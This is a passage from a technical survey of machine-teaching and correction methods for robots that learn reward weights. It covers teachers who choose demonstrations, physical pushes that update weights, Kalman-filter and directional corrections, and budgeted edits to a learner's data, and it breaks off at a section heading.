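The instructive rule plans a demonstration but doesn't respond to what the learner has already picked up. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that updates its weights after every demonstration:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηₜ(Φ(ξₜ) − E[Φ])

The term in brackets is the gradient of the maximum-entropy model, computed from one demonstration ξₜ and its starting state instead of from an average over all demonstrations. The step size is ηₜ.

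What a learner infers from a demonstration depends on its current weight and how it updates. In the toy coffee task, a learner that starts with a weight of zero and uses a step size of 1 expects a count of 0.5. One trip around the laptop raises its weight to 0.5, a second to 0.88, a third to 1.17 and a fourth to 1.41. The target is 1.39, so the teacher should stop after the fourth trip. A fifth would raise the weight to 1.60, and a trip over the laptop would lower it to 0.60. A learner that processed the same four trips as a batch would find no finite weight that fits them.

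Kamalaruban and colleagues' "omniscient" teacher knows both. Before each round, it calculates how each available demonstration would change the learner's weights and picks the one that would bring them closest to the target. The demonstrations must still be genuine runs of the expert's policy.

They proved that this teacher can bring the learner's lost reward below ε with a number of demonstrations that grows only as log(1/ε). The growth is logarithmic because each demonstration removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the target weights. If the fraction is a half, seven demonstrations reduce the distance by more than 99%.

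The proof assumes that the learner's reward function is flexible enough to produce a policy within ε/2 of the expert's, and that the teacher knows weights that do so. It also assumes that every round offers a demonstration that moves the weights almost straight towards the target. This last assumption is the hardest to meet, because the permitted deviation shrinks with the fourth power of ε. Halving ε, the acceptable loss, makes the permitted deviation 16 times smaller. The toy example violates this assumption after the learner's fourth trip, when both available trips would move its weights further from the target.

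Few teachers could know a learner this well, so Kamalaruban and colleagues also designed a "blackbox" teacher that does not know the learner's weights or update rule. It periodically asks the learner to perform the task from every starting state, then demonstrates the task from the state where the learner's behaviour and the expert's differ most in true reward.

They compared the two with a teacher who picks demonstrations at random, in a driving simulator with 40 short roads of eight types. The learner already knew how to avoid cars and stones, but still had to learn to stay off the grass, keep its distance from pedestrians and keep out of the lane reserved for cars with several passengers. The omniscient teacher brought the weights to the target fastest, and the blackbox teacher was still much faster than the random one. On the roads with a reserved lane, the blackbox teacher reduced lost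 reward faster than the omniscient one, because it targets the largest loss directly while the omniscient teacher minimises the distance between weights.

The same strategy failed when the learner's reward could not represent the expert's preference. In another version of the simulator, the expert liked the reserved lane except when police were present. A linear reward has one weight for the lane and one for the police, so it cannot express a penalty that applies only to the combination. The blackbox teacher kept demonstrating those roads because the loss there was large, though the learner made no progress, and its learner ended up worse overall than the random teacher's. A teacher that targets the largest error needs a way to detect when that error is not shrinking. In this case, adding squared terms to the learner's reward fixed the problem.

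### Fewer looks at the learner

The blackbox teacher also uses many test drives. In these experiments, it used five drives from each of the 40 starting points after every five demonstrations, so planning five lessons took 200 test drives. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2024) allowed the teacher one test drive per demonstration.

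With so little feedback, the teacher has to run IRL on the learner. Each round has three steps:

1. The teacher chooses a road for the test drive, picking the one where its current picture of the learner could be most badly wrong. It measures this by the 95th percentile of the possible loss.
2. It updates its estimate of the learner's reward to fit the new drive, starting from the previous estimate.
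3. It shows the demonstration that is least likely under the learner's estimated policy, relative to how likely it is under the expert's.

Older test drives are a problem in this scheme because the learner has changed since making them. Zayanov and colleagues gave them less weight when choosing roads and ignored them when updating the estimate. They ran 16 trials in a version of the same driving simulator and counted the demonstrations needed to bring lost reward below each of three thresholds.

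| What the teacher sees | Loss below 2 | Loss below 1 | Loss below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; random demonstrations | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| One drive per round, treating all past drives as current | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| One drive per round, on a random road | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| One drive per round, on a chosen road | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| The learner's full policy | 5 | 11 | 27 |

One well-chosen drive per round closed most of the gap between seeing nothing and seeing everything. Choosing the road carefully helped early on but saved only three demonstrations by the last threshold. Teachers who mistook old behaviour for current behaviour did worse than those who didn't look at all. (Zayanov and colleagues left out SCOT because it had done no better than random selection in this simulator in earlier work.)

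The teacher also modelled the learner incorrectly. It assumed the learner planned ahead to maximise a reward, but the simulated learner only scored the features of the next cell and imitated the expert's choices. The results are more convincing because the method worked despite this mismatch, at least on roads ten cells long.

In *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2020), a teacher who gets no feedback from the learner can choose only the order of a fixed set of demonstrations. Order matters because the learner takes one step per demonstration and its step size falls as 1/t, so the tenth demonstration moves the weights only a tenth as far as it would have if it had come first. Order would make no difference to a batch learner, which uses only the average of the demonstrations.

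The omniscient teacher's rule can be simplified by dropping the terms that depend on the learner's current weights. The teacher then shows the demonstrations with the highest true reward first. On grids, these are mostly runs that start close to the goal, so the lesson goes from easy to hard. In a version without a teacher, called self-paced learning, the learner has all the demonstrations but at first uses only those that its current weights make probable, then gradually adds the others.

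To test whether this works with flawed demonstrations, they replaced 10% or 30% of the expert's actions with random ones. The table gives the remaining distance between the learner's feature counts and the expert's, multiplied by 100.

| Random actions | Random order | Highest reward first | Whole pile at every step | Self-paced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.7 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
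| 30% | 8.9 | 2.5 | 14 | 6.3 |

Random actions barely hurt the teacher's ordering, because a run full of them usually earns less reward and so comes late in the sequence, when the learner's weights have almost stopped changing. The self-paced learner can judge runs only by its own weights, and at 30% the random actions affected it more. With flawless demonstrations, the best-first order cut the error in feature counts by more than half but reduced lost reward only from 3.7 to 3.0.

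Troussard and colleagues then tested a physical robot, a Franka Emika Panda arm that had to carry a ball on a spoon past obstacles and drop it into a cup. A person guided the arm through the task 33 times from different starting positions, and the researchers divided the arm's postures into 40 regions so that the algorithm could handle them. Showing the best runs first again beat a random order, but by less than in simulation. They suggested that the gain might be smaller because the regions were coarse, or because the person was acting on intuition rather than maximising any reward. The advantage also disappeared when the learner used an optimiser that adapts its own step sizes. Much of the benefit of a good order therefore seems to come from the shrinking steps, which an engineer could change.

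### Learners with limits of their own

All of these learners would copy the expert if they could. In *Learner-aware Teaching*, Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) considered learners whose preferences or constraints conflict with the demonstration. For instance, an autopilot might drive only on motorways for safety, while the teacher demonstrates the most fuel-efficient route.

Their example is a grid where a star is worth 1 and a plus sign is worth 0.9. The best policy is to go to the nearest star and keep collecting it. But the learner has to avoid certain coloured cells, some of which are next to the stars, so it chooses the permitted behaviour whose feature counts are closest to the demonstration's.

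For example, suppose a star is worth 1 and a plus is worth 0.9. There is time to collect 100 objects, but the learner's constraint allows at most 10 stars. The teacher demonstrates collecting 100 stars and no pluses. The closest the learner can get is 10 stars and no pluses, worth 10. It could have collected 10 stars and 90 pluses, worth 91, but the 90 pluses would take it further from what the teacher did. A teacher who knows about the constraint should demonstrate collecting pluses, the second-best object.

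Tschiatschek and colleagues tested this on ten random grids with five simulated learners, each with more cells to avoid than the one before. The learner with no such preferences earned a reward of about 8.0 whether or not the teacher took preferences into account. The learner with the mildest preferences earned 0.01 after optimal demonstrations and 7.20 after demonstrations that took its preferences into account. For the learner with the strictest preferences, the figures were 0.00 and 1.30. Almost all of the loss under the mildest preferences therefore came from demonstrations that ignored them, while most of the loss under the strictest came from the preferences themselves.

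If the teacher does not know the constraints, it can learn about them from the learner's responses. One of the two methods they tried keeps a map of the feature counts the learner might reach and rules out a region each time the learner falls short. The other starts from the counts the learner just achieved and demonstrates counts further in the direction of the true reward. In the example above, the teacher might follow the failed lesson with 50 stars and 36 pluses. The learner still stops at 10 stars but now copies the 36 pluses, and its reward rises from 10 to 42.4.

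In tests with hard limits, a teacher who knew the constraints got the learner to 7.62 and one who ignored them got it to 3.94. A cautious teacher who assumed the strictest possible constraints managed only 1.68. The mapping method reached 7.50 after three rounds but later slipped to 6.85 because of approximation errors. The directional method was slower, at 6.14 after three rounds, but ended at 7.64. (A related problem arises when teacher and learner perceive different features, so that the learner cannot see part of what the demonstration is about.)

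### Withholding data from a biased learner

A learner's assumptions, like its constraints, can hinder learning. Suppose the coffee robot starts out fairly sure that people care little about laptops. Its prior for the weight is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The owner's true weight is ln 4, about 1.39, and the ten recorded trips match it exactly, with eight around the laptop and two over it. The prior lowers the robot's most probable weight to 0.90. If the teacher hides one of the trips over the laptop, the estimate rises to 1.16. If the teacher hides both, it rises to 1.48, the closest of the three to the true weight, even though the remaining trips misrepresent the owner's behaviour.

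Çelikok, Murena and Kaski (2023) proved a general version of this result in *Teaching to Learn*. They define manipulation as the difference between what a learner concludes with the teacher and what it would have concluded alone from all the data. If the learner's biases are unsuitable for the task and the teacher cannot change them, the teacher must accept either some manipulation or a worse result than the learner could have reached.

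The experiment tested the idea on simulated users building regression models, rather than on IRL. The users chose from 10 independent variables and 15 that largely duplicated one another. A user who doesn't understand duplication wants to include every variable that correlates with the outcome. An assistant can prevent this by showing only one variable from each group of duplicates, or it can take time to explain the concept, though in the simulation the explanation works only half the time. When only the current data set counted, hiding the duplicates was the most efficient strategy.

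That strategy does not teach the user the concept. On ten new data sets without an assistant, the average loss from mistakes was 12.34 for users who had not learned the concept and 2.18 for those who had. When the assistant's objective gave equal weight to future performance, explaining the concept became the better choice.

Likewise, the coffee robot has a good weight after its doctored lesson, but it will underestimate the next owner's preferences just as it did this one's. More data would help the robot, unlike the regression users, who misread the evidence. If 80 trips out of 100 went around the laptop, the robot's estimate would reach 1.31 with nothing hidden.

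### Human teachers with an outdated picture

Adaptive teaching depends on the teacher's understanding of the learner, which can go out of date. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) studied a household robot with several teachers who don't see each other's lessons. One family member might teach it where the mug goes, unaware that another did so days earlier.

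Instead of giving demonstrations, a teacher can show the robot pairs of arrangements and say which is better. Larian and colleagues found that five demonstrations narrow down the reward weights more than five such comparisons, although comparisons narrow them down more if the teacher can give as many as they like. A teacher who knows the weights can pick a pair that eliminates three quarters of the possible range, whereas a robot that asks its own yes-or-no questions can at best halve the range with each one, on average.

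In simulations, a robot that asked its own questions needed about 32 rounds to get close to a reward with 20 weights. Teachers who always knew what the robot had learned needed about 16. Four teachers who took turns, unaware of one another, needed about 22. Mirenzi and Admoni then let the robot begin each teacher's turn by showing a pair of its own, chosen to correct whatever that teacher was most wrong about, which reduced the number to about 19.

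They repeated the comparison with 101 people, who taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each person alternated with a hidden, simulated co-teacher. The robot's final estimate was closer to the true reward when it corrected its teacher's understanding than when it stayed silent, but the effect was small (0.30 standard deviations). Participants removed nearly as much regret in their own turns when the robot gave a plain summary of its beliefs as when it corrected their understanding, and the difference (0.07 standard deviations) was not significant.

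Another option is to train the teacher. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) uses an algorithm to find near-optimal demonstrations for an example task, then guides novices towards giving similar ones. The hypothesis is that people who have practised on one skill will also teach the next one better, without an algorithm to find near-optimal demonstrations for it.

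## From 2017: people correct the robot's motion

Someone sitting beside a robot that is carrying coffee is more likely to wait until the cup is heading over a laptop and then push the arm aside than to plan a sequence of demonstrations. Bajcsy and colleagues showed how the robot can use that push to update its reward weights while it is still carrying the cup.

### From a push to new weights

The robot repeats four steps throughout the task:

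1. It plans the trajectory ξ_R that has the highest reward θ̂ · Φ(ξ) under its current weights θ̂, and follows it. The controller acts like a spring and a damper, so it pulls the arm towards the planned path but gives way to a person's hand.
2. If the person pushes, the robot estimates the trajectory ξ_H that they want by bending its own plan in the direction of the force.
3. It shifts its weights by the difference in feature counts between the two trajectories: θ̂_new = θ̂ + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)), where α is a step size.
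4. It plans a new best trajectory with the new weights.

The formula for the second step is ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H. U_H is the force at the moment of the push and zero at all other times, and μ determines how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the bend over the neighbouring points and keeps the ends fixed. Without it, the "intended" trajectory ξ_H would differ from the old one, ξ_R, only at the point of the push.

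For example, suppose the robot plans to pass the laptop at distances of 40, 20, 10, 20 and 40 centimetres, a total of 130. The owner pushes the arm 20 centimetres further away at the closest point. If the neighbouring points move by half as much, the distances become 40, 30, 30, 30 and 40, a total of 170. The total has risen by 40, so with α = 0.02, the laptop weight rises by 0.02 × 40 = 0.8.

Because the robot has changed its reward and not just its path, it would also avoid a second laptop further along. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of the same work, compares this robot in simulation with one that adopts the bent path but learns nothing. The learning robot kept away from the laptop by itself after four corrections, while the other needed more corrections and more effort from the simulated person.

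### Where the update comes from

The derivation starts from the noisily rational model and adds a cost for human effort. A person would like the best possible trajectory, but bending the robot's plan takes work, so they settle for a better one nearby:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) = exp(θ · Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²) / Z(θ)

The constant λ is the price of effort. As before, Z(θ) adds up the numerator over every trajectory the person could have asked for, which would take far too long during a push. Bajcsy and colleagues replaced it with a bell curve centred on the robot's own plan, a technique called Laplace's method. They kept the height of that curve, exp(θ · Φ(ξ_R)), and treated everything else about it as constant. This gives

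log P ≈ θ · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²

The right-hand side is a straight line in θ, so by itself it would push the weights towards infinity. A prior prevents that. The robot assumes that the true weights follow a bell curve around its initial weights θ̂₀, with variance α. After several pushes, the most probable weights are those that maximise

Σ θ · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − ‖θ − θ̂₀‖² / 2α

where the sum runs over the pushes. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ̂ = θ̂₀ + αΣ(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)), which is the update in step 3, applied once per push. The effort term has disappeared because it does not contain θ. The step size α now has a meaning too: it expresses how wrong the robot thinks its initial weights might be.

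All of this treats θ · Φ as a reward. For a cost, which the robot would minimise, the update needs a minus sign. (Bajcsy and colleagues derived the rule for a reward but scored their user study with a cost.)

The update resembles the one Kamalaruban and colleagues later used for a learner that sees one demonstration at a time. That learner compares the demonstration's feature counts with the average it expects, whereas this robot compares the bent path with its single best plan. The robot learns only while somebody is pushing it, so once the motion looks right and the person lets go, the weights stop changing, even if they differ from the true ones.

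Bajcsy and colleagues made several approximations besides Laplace's method. In the full problem, the true weights are hidden from the robot, and an ideal robot would plan its movements partly to learn about them. Their robot instead plans as if it will learn the true weights at the next moment, so it never experiments. It keeps one best estimate of the weights instead of a probability for each possible value. It also works with whole trajectories, so it doesn't have to calculate the best action in every state, and it treats successive pushes as independent evidence.

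Losey and colleagues measured part of what the faster method loses, using a simulation simple enough for a more exact calculation. The robot using the more exact calculation had a normalised regret of 0.55, and the fast one had 0.62. Neither robot experimented, so the comparison doesn't show what a robot loses by never experimenting.

### Ten people and a cup

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a JACO2, a robot arm with seven joints. Ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, corrected it in three tasks: keeping a cup upright, keeping it low over the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. The robot started each task with the wrong reward. Each person did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that gave way to a push and then returned to its original path.

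People pushed the learning robot with less total force (F = 86.3) and for less time (F = 75.5), and it followed the desired motion more closely (F = 21.9). All three differences were significant at p < 0.0001. On seven-point scales where higher was better, participants gave the learning robot 5.1 and the other robot 1.7 for understanding what they wanted, and 5.1 and 1.25 for needing little correction.

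Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. One said that after a hard enough push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" and then did things correctly. This description is fair, because the robot replans its whole path when its weights change.

The robot that could not learn was easy to beat, because people had to keep holding its arm in place for as much of the 15-second trip as they wanted to change. Each task also had only one unknown weight, which made learning easier because the robot never had to work out which weight a push was meant to correct.

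### One push, several features

With more than one unknown weight, a push usually changes several feature counts at once. Suppose the coffee robot's owner pushes the arm away from the laptop and also lifts the arm by 6 centimetres at the closest point and 3 centimetres at the points on either side. The count for staying low drops by 12. With α = 0.02, the laptop weight still rises by 0.8, but the weight for lowness falls by 0.24. The owner did not intend to correct the height and will now have to push the cup back down.

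In *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues proposed that the robot should assume each push is about one feature. In principle, the robot would compute how adjusting each weight in turn would change the feature counts of its best trajectory, and pick the weight whose effect best matches the push. That takes too long to do in real time, so the robot instead picks the feature whose count changed most and updates only that weight. In the example, the laptop weight rises by 0.8 and the other stays the same. This method requires features on comparable scales. If the robot measured height in millimetres, the change in lowness would be 120 instead of 12, and the robot would infer that the push was about height.

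Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted the cup closer to the table but tended to pull it towards their own body as well. The person had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps when the robot updated all the weights, and 3.56 when it updated only one. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two update rules performed identically.

Results with twelve people were mixed. In the harder of two tasks, where the cup's tilt and height both started out wrong, updating one feature at a time brought the final weights closer in direction to the true ones, and a robot planning with them would have lost less reward. In the easier task, where only the height was wrong, the one-feature rule disturbed the tilt less, but the robot learned the height significantly worse. In both tasks, the rule moved the weights in the wrong direction less often, and participants noticed that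 they had less to undo. Overall, though, it made no significant difference to how long or how hard they pushed, or to the reward lost in the arm's actual motion.

Under this rule, if a person deliberately lowers and levels the cup in one movement, the robot learns only one of the two corrections. The researchers had told the participants which rule the robot was using, so the participants could have adapted their pushes to it. An owner who doesn't know the rule would not have that advantage.

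The opposite problem arises when several pushes express one intention. To get the cup around a tall lamp, someone might lift the arm, move it sideways and lower it again. The lift alone looks like a preference for carrying the cup high. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) therefore rejected the assumption that corrections are independent and argued that a robot misses crucial information when it learns from each one separately.

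### Keeping track of doubt

Some pushes are ambiguous even if the person makes them perfectly. If the laptop is right next to a side table, a push away from one is also a push away from the other. A robot that keeps only a single best estimate of the reward will start avoiding both, and has no record that its evidence about the table is weak.

Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, gave the robot such a record by using a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The hidden quantity is θ and the measurements are the feature counts of the corrected trajectories. The update looks almost the same as before, except that a matrix K replaces the step size α:

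θ̂_new = θ̂ + K(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

K = PHᵀ(HPHᵀ + N)⁻¹

P is the robot's uncertainty about the weights, N is the noise in the person's corrections, and H describes how much the feature counts of the best trajectory would change if the weights changed. After each correction, P shrinks to (I − KH)P. (The full version also lets preferences drift a little between corrections, which adds to P each time.)

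With a single weight, P, H, N and K are ordinary numbers. If P = 1, H = 2 and N = 4, then K = 2/(4 + 4) = 0.25, and P falls to 0.5. For the next correction, K is 1/6, so an identical push moves the weight two thirds as far. If the laptop is so far from the robot's path that its weight doesn't affect the plan, H is zero, so K is zero and a push doesn't change the weight.

That last case suggests how to get better corrections. The robot can calculate how much its uncertainty will shrink before the person touches it, so it can choose a starting position where its path runs close to whatever it is least sure about. Once the corrections stop, it can also use P to plan cautiously, by considering weights one standard deviation either side of its estimate and planning for the worst of them. In Losey and O'Malley's example, this meant keeping away from the table it was unsure about.

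They compared three robots in simulation, with 48 possible arrangements of starting position, laptop and table. The two robots with a Kalman filter reduced their regret and the error in their weights faster than the third, which used the 2017 rule. Choosing the arrangement helped most when the robot had a good estimate of one weight and a poor estimate of the other.

The filter assumes more about the person than the 2017 rule does. The rule only requires a correction to be an improvement, but the filter treats it as a noisy attempt at the best trajectory. Under that assumption, a gentle push in the right direction suggests that the robot is already nearly right. The simulated people broke this assumption by moving only one point of the path towards where they wanted it, and the filter still learned faster. Losey and O'Malley did not test the filter on real people.

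### Using only the direction

Under any rule that depends on the size of a correction, a push that helps at first can become an overcorrection as the robot improves. Suppose the cup is 5 centimetres too close to the laptop, and being too far away is equally bad. Any push of less than 10 centimetres is then an improvement. When the cup is only 1 centimetre too close, the limit is 2 centimetres, and a 3-centimetre push teaches the robot to hold the cup too far away.

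Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2022), in *Learning From Human Directional Corrections*, avoided this by ignoring the size of the correction. They assume only that a small step in the correction's direction would improve the motion. Half of all possible directions meet this condition, however close the robot's motion already is to the best one.

Each correction then gives a constraint on the weights, much like those that SCOT collects from demonstrations. Let a be the correction to the robot's motor commands u, and let ∇R(u; θ) be the direction in which changing those commands would increase the reward fastest. The person's true weights must satisfy

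a · ∇R(u; θ) > 0

Because the reward is linear in θ, this condition keeps the weights on one side of a flat boundary and rules out the rest. The boundary runs exactly through the robot's current estimate. The robot's plan is already the best one for that estimate, so no small change would improve it and ∇R is zero there. (Jin and colleagues minimise a cost, which reverses the inequality.)

Every cut passes through the current estimate, so the estimate should be near the middle of the remaining region. Jin and colleagues use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region. With this choice, each correction removes at least 1/r of the region's volume, where r is the number of weights, by a theorem from 1988. In one of their simulations, with four weights between 0 and 5, it takes at most 55 corrections to shrink the region to the volume of a four-dimensional cube with sides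 of 0.2.

Jin and colleagues describe this as convergence to the true weights, but the theorem is about volume. A region 5 units long and 0.06 wide in the other three directions would also be small enough for the algorithm to stop, although the estimate could be more than 2 units from the true weights. Brown and Niekum had raised a similar objection to Cakmak and Lopes's use of volume.

The robot can learn the scale of the weights from corrections only because these tests, like Amin and colleagues' tasks, include a fixed, known reward. In these tests, it is the reward for reaching the goal. Without a known reward, any positive multiple of the true weights inside the starting region would be consistent with every correction.

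The guarantee also depends on accurate corrections, because a cut in the wrong place permanently removes the true weights. The robot can reduce this risk by averaging several corrections before each cut. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) applies the same idea to a controller with safety limits, and its method can detect when learning has failed because the starting region contained no suitable weights.

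In practice, the estimates did reach the true weights in simulation. Jin and colleagues compared their method with the 2017 rule on a pendulum that had to swing itself upright, using three sizes of correction. With the largest, the 2017 rule brought the lost reward close to zero, but after 30 corrections it shot up again, as overcorrection would predict. A correction 20% smaller avoided that, and a still smaller one made learning slow. With the two larger sizes, the rule also settled on the wrong weights, though for a time these produced the right motion. (The paper prints this rule with a plus sign, which is wrong for a cost. It is probably a misprint, since a rule that moved the weights the wrong way should not have brought the lost reward down.)

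Seventeen volunteers from Purdue's engineering college then played two computer games. In one they taught a robot arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and in the other they taught a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, to fly through a gate and land. They played five rounds of each game with each method, without knowing which method they were using. A round counted as a failure after 20 corrections in the arm game or 15 in the quadrotor game.

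| Game | Measure | Direction only | 2017 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | Successful rounds | 98% | 80% |
| Arm | Corrections per successful round | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Arm | Failed rounds before steady success | 0 | 0.82 |
| Quadrotor | Successful rounds | 94% | 82% |
| Quadrotor | Corrections per successful round | 3.3 | 12.2 |
| Quadrotor | Failed rounds before steady success | 0 | 0.24 |

Every difference except the last was significant at the 5% level. The threefold saving in corrections is impressive, but the games put the 2017 rule at a disadvantage because players set the size of each correction by how long they held down a key. Someone pushing a real robot arm can judge the size much more easily, because they can feel the arm resist and see how far it has moved.

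A successful round is also weak evidence that the weights are right. In the pendulum simulation, the motion was right after about 10 corrections, but the weights took about 20. Neither robot in the games had a feature for the obstacle or the gate. Their features were simple functions of joint angles or position, so the players were shaping a path through one particular scene. If the gate were moved, the learned reward would still send the quadrotor to the gate's old position.

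The last test used a real quadrotor, a Parrot Mambo, and one person who had practised on the game. The first flight missed the gate on the right, the second was too low, and an emergency stop ended the third just before the drone would have hit a pillar. The person gave one correction during each of these flights, the third just before the stop. The fourth flight went through the gate and landed on the target.

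### Comparing each input with its neighbours

People teach robots in more than one way. The coffee robot's owner might guide the arm through the whole trip once, push it the next day, and later say which of two attempts was better. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, noted that earlier robots could combine such inputs only if they had prior information about the task or used reinforcement learning to find the best trajectory. Either requirement is awkward for a robot that has to learn while someone is holding its arm.

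Their learner instead compares whatever the person provides with nearby alternatives. It assumes that a demonstrated or corrected motion is better than slightly altered versions of it. A stated preference is already a comparison. For two trajectories A and B, the noisily rational model becomes

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

so the robot can learn from all three kinds of input in the same way, and the sum over every possible trajectory is gone.

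Suppose the owner guides the cup past the laptop at a distance of 30 centimetres, and the robot generates alternatives at 25 and 35. If 30 is better than 25, keeping the cup away from the laptop has some value. If 30 is also better than 35, another 5 centimetres are not worth the longer route. One demonstration therefore sets both a lower and an upper limit on how much distance from the laptop matters relative to a short route.

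The assumption is again stronger than in the 2017 rule. If the owner wants a distance of 30 centimetres but gives up pushing at 20, the correction is better than the robot's original 10 but worse than an altered version at 25. A robot that assumes the correction is better than both will underestimate how much the owner cares about distance.

### When people step in

These methods all learn from how a person changes the motion, but none uses when the person decided to intervene. If someone lets the arm travel most of the way before grabbing it, the first part of the motion was presumably acceptable. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested whether a robot can learn from this timing.

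They used data from one of their earlier studies, in which 120 people supervised a robot arm putting blocks into matching coloured holes. The arm sometimes headed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one, and participants could take hold of it at any time. Participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it was following a fixed script. The data contain 3,585 corrections, and the analysis uses only the first one in each trial.

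Wang and colleagues proposed three uses for the timing of corrections, and two of them worked. The first was to find out what prompts people to intervene. A model with seven features of the robot's motion predicted the moment of correction better than one that used only the motion's efficiency, the feature the noisily rational model would suggest. Whether the arm was moving straight towards its goal mattered for corrections in the middle of the motion. Predictions mostly improved when the researchers left out the arm's distance from the goal.

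Timing also helped the robot guess early where the person wanted the block to go. As soon as someone grabs the arm, the robot can measure where they took hold of it and which way they started to move it. Adding the time of the grab made the guess more accurate when the analysis left out corrections from the last tenth of the motion. When those were included, the robot did better without timing. People making these late corrections usually grabbed the arm close to the target, so its position already indicated where the target was. The researchers had also chosen how heavily to weight timing by testing on corrections from the first 80% of the motion, which may have hurt the results for late corrections.

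Timing did not help identify the exact target after the correction was over, because people let go of the arm very close to the hole. It might help in a task where the final position gives less information about the target.

These results concern target positions, not reward weights, so they don't show that using timing would improve the weights in a task like carrying coffee. In their earlier study, Wang and colleagues found that people tended to step in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. A robot that treats every early push as a sign of a serious mistake could therefore change weights that were already right.

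## 2020 to 2022: a teacher rewrites the data within a budget

A teacher can edit the data instead of correcting the motion. In 2020, a group at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm proposed a method for this called correctional learning. A teacher who knows a system's true parameters intercepts the learner's observations and alters a limited number of them.

The idea comes from system identification, the branch of control engineering that builds models from measurements. In *Cooperative System Identification via Correctional Learning*, Lourenço, Mattila and colleagues (2020) developed it for learners that estimate probabilities. Winqvist and colleagues first applied a version of it to a robot's reward in 2023, but the 2020 version already fits the toy coffee task, where the share of trips that go around the laptop determines the weight the robot infers.

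### Why not just tell the learner?

Lourenço and colleagues give several reasons why sending the learner the parameters may not work, even when the teacher knows them. The teacher's knowledge may be abstract, like a driving instructor's. The teacher and the learner may use different models, so the learner can't use the teacher's parameters. The model may be too big to send, like the language model GPT-3, whose parameters take up about 350 gigabytes. Privacy rules or diplomatic concerns may also prevent the transfer.

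The first reason is weak, because the teacher needs the true probability of every observation to calculate the best edits, and an instructor who cannot put their knowledge into numbers cannot supply those probabilities. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a more plausible case, in which a person knows exactly which facts to extract from web pages and can pick good examples, but could not write the model that extracts them. Such a person could correct a learner's examples by eye, though not optimally.

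Size is also a poor reason. A teacher who may change up to ten of 1,000 yes-or-no observations can produce about 2⁷⁸ different data sets, so the edits convey at most 78 bits. The learner would have to get the rest of the 350 gigabytes from the data.

The mismatch between models is a more serious problem, and edited data can get around it. The teacher and learner can agree on how often each observation occurs even if their models use different parameters. If the frequencies in the data match the true probabilities, the learner can work out the right parameters for its own model. (Lourenço and colleagues, however, assume in their analysis that both use the same class of models.) But a learner that could read a list of true frequencies would not need edited data. This argument, like the one from forbidden transfers, therefore works only if the learner accepts only observations.

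Zhu and colleagues give two examples of such learners. A geologist cannot copy her knowledge into a student's head and has to show the student rocks, and an attacker can send emails to a spam filter but cannot change its settings. Zhu and colleagues had already formulated the general problem of teaching within a budget and pointed out that attacks on training data have the same form. The KTH group used this formulation to help the learner and worked out how much a given number of edits can achieve.

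### Choosing the edits

In the batch version, the teacher sees all N observations before the learner sees any. The teacher looks for the altered data D̃ that

minimise V(p₀, p̃) subject to B(D, D̃) ≤ b

Here p₀ is the list of true probabilities, p̃ is the list of frequencies in the altered data, and V measures how far apart they are. B measures how much the teacher has changed the original data D, and b is the budget.

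When each observation falls into one of K categories, this becomes an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. The data go into a table with a row for each category and a column for each observation. Each column has a 1 in the row of the observed category and 0 everywhere else. Three trips that go around, over and around the laptop give the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The teacher then searches for a table D̃ of the same size that minimises ‖p₀ − p̃‖₂, the ordinary straight-line distance, under these conditions:

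- every entry of D̃ is 0 or 1, and every column adds up to 1;
- p̃ is the list of row totals divided by N;
- half the number of entries that differ between D and D̃ is at most b.

The half is there because changing one observation moves a 1 from one row to another, which alters two entries. Standard software can solve this kind of problem.

The choice of V matters if the learner will turn frequencies into reward weights. Suppose the coffee robot's owner has a weight of 3 for avoiding the laptop, and so goes around it on 95.3% of trips. With ten recorded trips, the closest possible share is 100%, so a teacher who minimises the distance between frequencies will make all ten trips go around. No finite weight fits that record. Nine out of ten is slightly further from the true share but gives a weight of 2.20. Lourenço and colleagues recommend a V that reflects how the learner fits its model.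 If the teacher doesn't know how the learner does this, they suggest the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A teacher using it here would choose nine.

### The error that no budget removes

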